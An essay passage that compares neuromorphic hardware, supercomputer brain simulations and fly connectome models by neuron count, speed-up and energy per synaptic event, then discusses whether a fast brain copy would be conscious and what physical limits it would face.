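*A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026), the latest BrainScaleS work, describes a routing chip that would join many BrainScaleS-2 units into a grid to make larger networks possible. The chip sends spikes without checking them for errors, since networks of spiking neurons can tolerate losing a few. Larger analog networks need more hardware because they can have only as many neurons as the hardware has circuits, whereas a digital processor can work through a thousand model neurons one after another.

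In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) describe a case for a standard equipment rack that will hold 24 chips when complete. Each chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, so the case will have about 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses, running about 1,000 times faster than biological ones. If each neuron had 17,500 synapses, the average for a human cortical neuron, the case would hold only about 180 neurons. Ilmberger and Schemmel expect to connect at least 120 chips in a rack, which would give 61,000 neurons with 256 synapses each.

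In a four-chip prototype, a spike took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel between chips. At a speed-up of 1,000, this delay corresponds to about a millisecond in the brain, which does little harm because it is a tenth of a typical membrane time constant. At 10,000, it would correspond to about 10 milliseconds, as long as the time constant itself, and many circuits would stop behaving like their models unless the links were faster too.

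The control boards in a full case use about 400 watts, more than ten times what the neuron chips use, which means each chip uses at most 1.7 watts. A brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 760 million of these chips, which would together use at most 1.3 gigawatts. A machine as efficient as living neurons would use 20 kilowatts at the same speed.

The energy for each synaptic event depends on how busy the network is, because the hardware uses most of its power whether or not neurons fire. If each neuron fires once per second of brain time, the neuron chips, which draw 40 watts or less, use at most 13 nanojoules per event. Living synapses use about 23 femtojoules, over half a million times less than that maximum. Ilmberger and Schemmel say they did not design the system for efficiency.

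Its predecessor, BrainScaleS-1, was larger because engineers left the chips joined on an uncut silicon wafer. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports that one wafer holds up to 180,000 neurons and 40 million synapses. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) reports that it runs 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as biological neurons.

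*Design Space Exploration of Hardware Spiking Neurons for Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey, gives the wafer's energy use as 0.1 to 10 nanojoules per spike. That range includes a cortical neuron's 0.2 nanojoules, but the wafer's neurons have only about 220 synapses each, so each synaptic event takes 20 to 2,000 times more energy than in a living neuron. The per-spike figure probably also leaves out most of the system's energy use. If each neuron fired once per second of brain time at a speed-up of 10,000, the wafer would use at most 18 watts on spikes, but the survey gives a peak of 2 kilowatts.

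Intel's Loihi 2, introduced in 2021, is a digital chip that calculates each neuron's voltage in steps. It holds up to a million neurons and can change its synapses as it runs. Intel's largest machine, Hala Point, combined 1,152 of these chips in 2024. Intel says it has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, uses at most 2,600 watts, and runs 20 times faster than a brain when used at full size, or up to 200 times faster with smaller networks. Intel also says it can process 380 trillion synaptic operations a second. By these figures each operation uses about 7 picojoules, 300 times more than a living synapse uses. It would take about 780 such machines to hold a brain's synapses, and their neurons would have only about 110 synapses each unless many neurons were left idle.

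Photonic neurons, which use light, are still at an early stage. In 2019 Johannes Feldmann and colleagues built a network on a chip with four neurons and 60 synapses. Each synapse was a patch of material that lets through more or less light depending on how its atoms are arranged. Light pulses could rearrange the atoms, which allowed the network to learn to recognise simple patterns. Light crosses such a chip in picoseconds, but the material takes longer to change. The lasers and detectors around a chip this small use far more energy than its synapses, so nobody can yet meaningfully compare its energy use with that of living synapses.

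Superconducting devices look better on both speed and energy. In 2018 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology made a synapse from a Josephson junction with tiny magnetic clusters inside it. The more the clusters line up, the stronger the synapse, and electrical pulses can change their alignment. The synapse could fire a billion times a second, a million times faster than a neuron's upper limit, and each spike took less than one attojoule (a thousandth of a femtojoule). If the refrigerator that cools it uses 500 watts for every watt of heat it removes, the total is still under 0.5 femtojoules, almost 50 times less than a living synapse uses. But this was a single device, and the energy figure leaves out the wires and neuron circuits that a network would need.

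| Device | Neurons | Synapses | Speed-up | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1 | 0.023 pJ |
| BrainScaleS-2, full case | 12,000 | 3 million | 1,000 | up to 13,000 pJ, neuron chips only |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 20–200 | 7 pJ |
| BrainScaleS-1, one wafer | 180,000 | 40 million | 1,000–10,000 | 0.5–45 pJ, probably incomplete |
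| Superconducting synapse | none | 1 | up to 1 million | under 0.0005 pJ with refrigeration |

No machine in the table is both fast and large. The analog machines reach the 1,000-fold speed-up that Hanson expects of a typical emulated worker, but they have fewer neurons than a fruit fly, or not many more.

### Simulations of whole brains

Supercomputers can simulate far more neurons but run them slowly. In 2013 a Japanese and German team used the K computer to simulate 1.73 billion simple neurons with 10.4 trillion synapses, and simulating one second of brain activity took 40 minutes. Jianfeng Feng's group at Fudan University later simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The simulation ran roughly 65 to 120 times slower than real time. It modeled each neuron as a single point with about 550 synapses, less than half the human average.

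The more detailed the neuron models, the smaller the network that is practical to simulate. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with about nine million neurons that had branching dendrites and 26 billion synapses. Each second of activity took about half a minute to simulate. Small networks of simple neurons can already run faster than biological ones on digital hardware. In 2023 a group in Aachen ran a model of a patch of cortex, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses, 20 times faster than real time.

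Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory capacity and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than arithmetic does. They consider the shortage of data a more basic problem. No method can record every spike from 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and researchers rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. The builders of the large human-scale simulations therefore choose connections to match averages, such as how densely one region connects to another, rather than copying a particular person's brain.

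The fruit fly is the largest animal for which researchers have complete adult wiring maps. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, and his colleagues published a model of the fly's brain with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They estimated each connection's strength by counting its synapses and used the neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding.

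The model gives every neuron the same electrical properties. It has no gap junctions, glia or learning, and its neurons stay silent until the researchers stimulate them. Its success suggests that the wiring alone determines a good deal, at least for reflexes like feeding.

A single graphics chip can run a nervous system the size of a fly's. In 2025 a team at Sandia National Laboratories fitted the fly's wiring onto 12 Loihi 2 chips and reported that it ran orders of magnitude faster than on ordinary processors, and that the speedup was largest when few neurons were firing. The fly is a good test for a fast copy because the hardware is ready and the remaining gaps are in the biology.

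Cost is one obstacle to moving from mapping a fly's brain to mapping a human's. The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

### Would the copy be a mind?

We can't conclude from these speeds that a fast copy would have experiences. Carlsmith sets consciousness aside and asks only what would match the brain's inputs and outputs, which a machine could do while working quite differently inside. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it also reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on somebody's diary fails this test. It might write just as the person did, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would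 probably invent one.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes in turn, and that silicon can carry this pattern of causes as well as cells can. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers defended a version of this view by imagining a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send exactly the same signals. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experience. If the experience faded during the operation, the person would be completely wrong about it while still thinking clearly. Chalmers found this very implausible and concluded that the experience would remain.

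The thought experiment assumes chips that copy everything affecting a neuron's signals, so it is subject to all the uncertainty about dendrites, glia and chemicals. The chips must also run at biological speed to work with the remaining neurons, and can speed up only after the last neuron is replaced. A functionalist can reply that running everything faster by the same factor preserves each cause and effect, but this holds only if the senses speed up as well.

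The philosopher John Searle thought that brains produce minds through their particular biology, and that running the right program would never be enough. He compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't get anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth places more weight on metabolism. He suggests that consciousness may depend on being a living thing that must constantly keep itself alive. A computer does not do this, even when it simulates a cell that does.

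The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects within the hardware, whatever program is running. According to the theory, an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect emulation of a brain, while a machine whose parts physically influence one another as neurons do might have a great deal. If Tononi is right, Drexler's brain-like machine is a much better candidate for a mind than the same brain simulated on graphics chips.

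Asking the copy would not settle the matter, because an accurate copy of a person would say it was conscious whichever theory was true. The dispute also has little bearing on what a fast copy could do, since a machine without experiences might still do an engineer's work far faster than a person could.

A fast mind would still have to wait for the parts of engineering that aren't thinking, though. A message through optical fibre to the far side of the world and back takes at least a fifth of a second, which would seem like more than two days to a mind sped up a million times. If a camera took a thousand pictures a second, the wait between pictures would seem like 17 minutes.

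If a project needs nine weeks of thought and one week of laboratory work, thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the thought to an hour and a half, but the project still takes just over a week. Thinking a million times faster would save less than another hour and a half.

Designers could give such a mind a simulated world that runs as fast as it does, or machines that move faster than people. Yannik Stradmann and Johannes Schemmel have used BrainScaleS-2 to control high-speed robotics. But the force needed to move an object along a given path rises with the square of the speed, so if a mind ran 1,000 times faster, moving a hand fast enough to keep up would take a million times the force.
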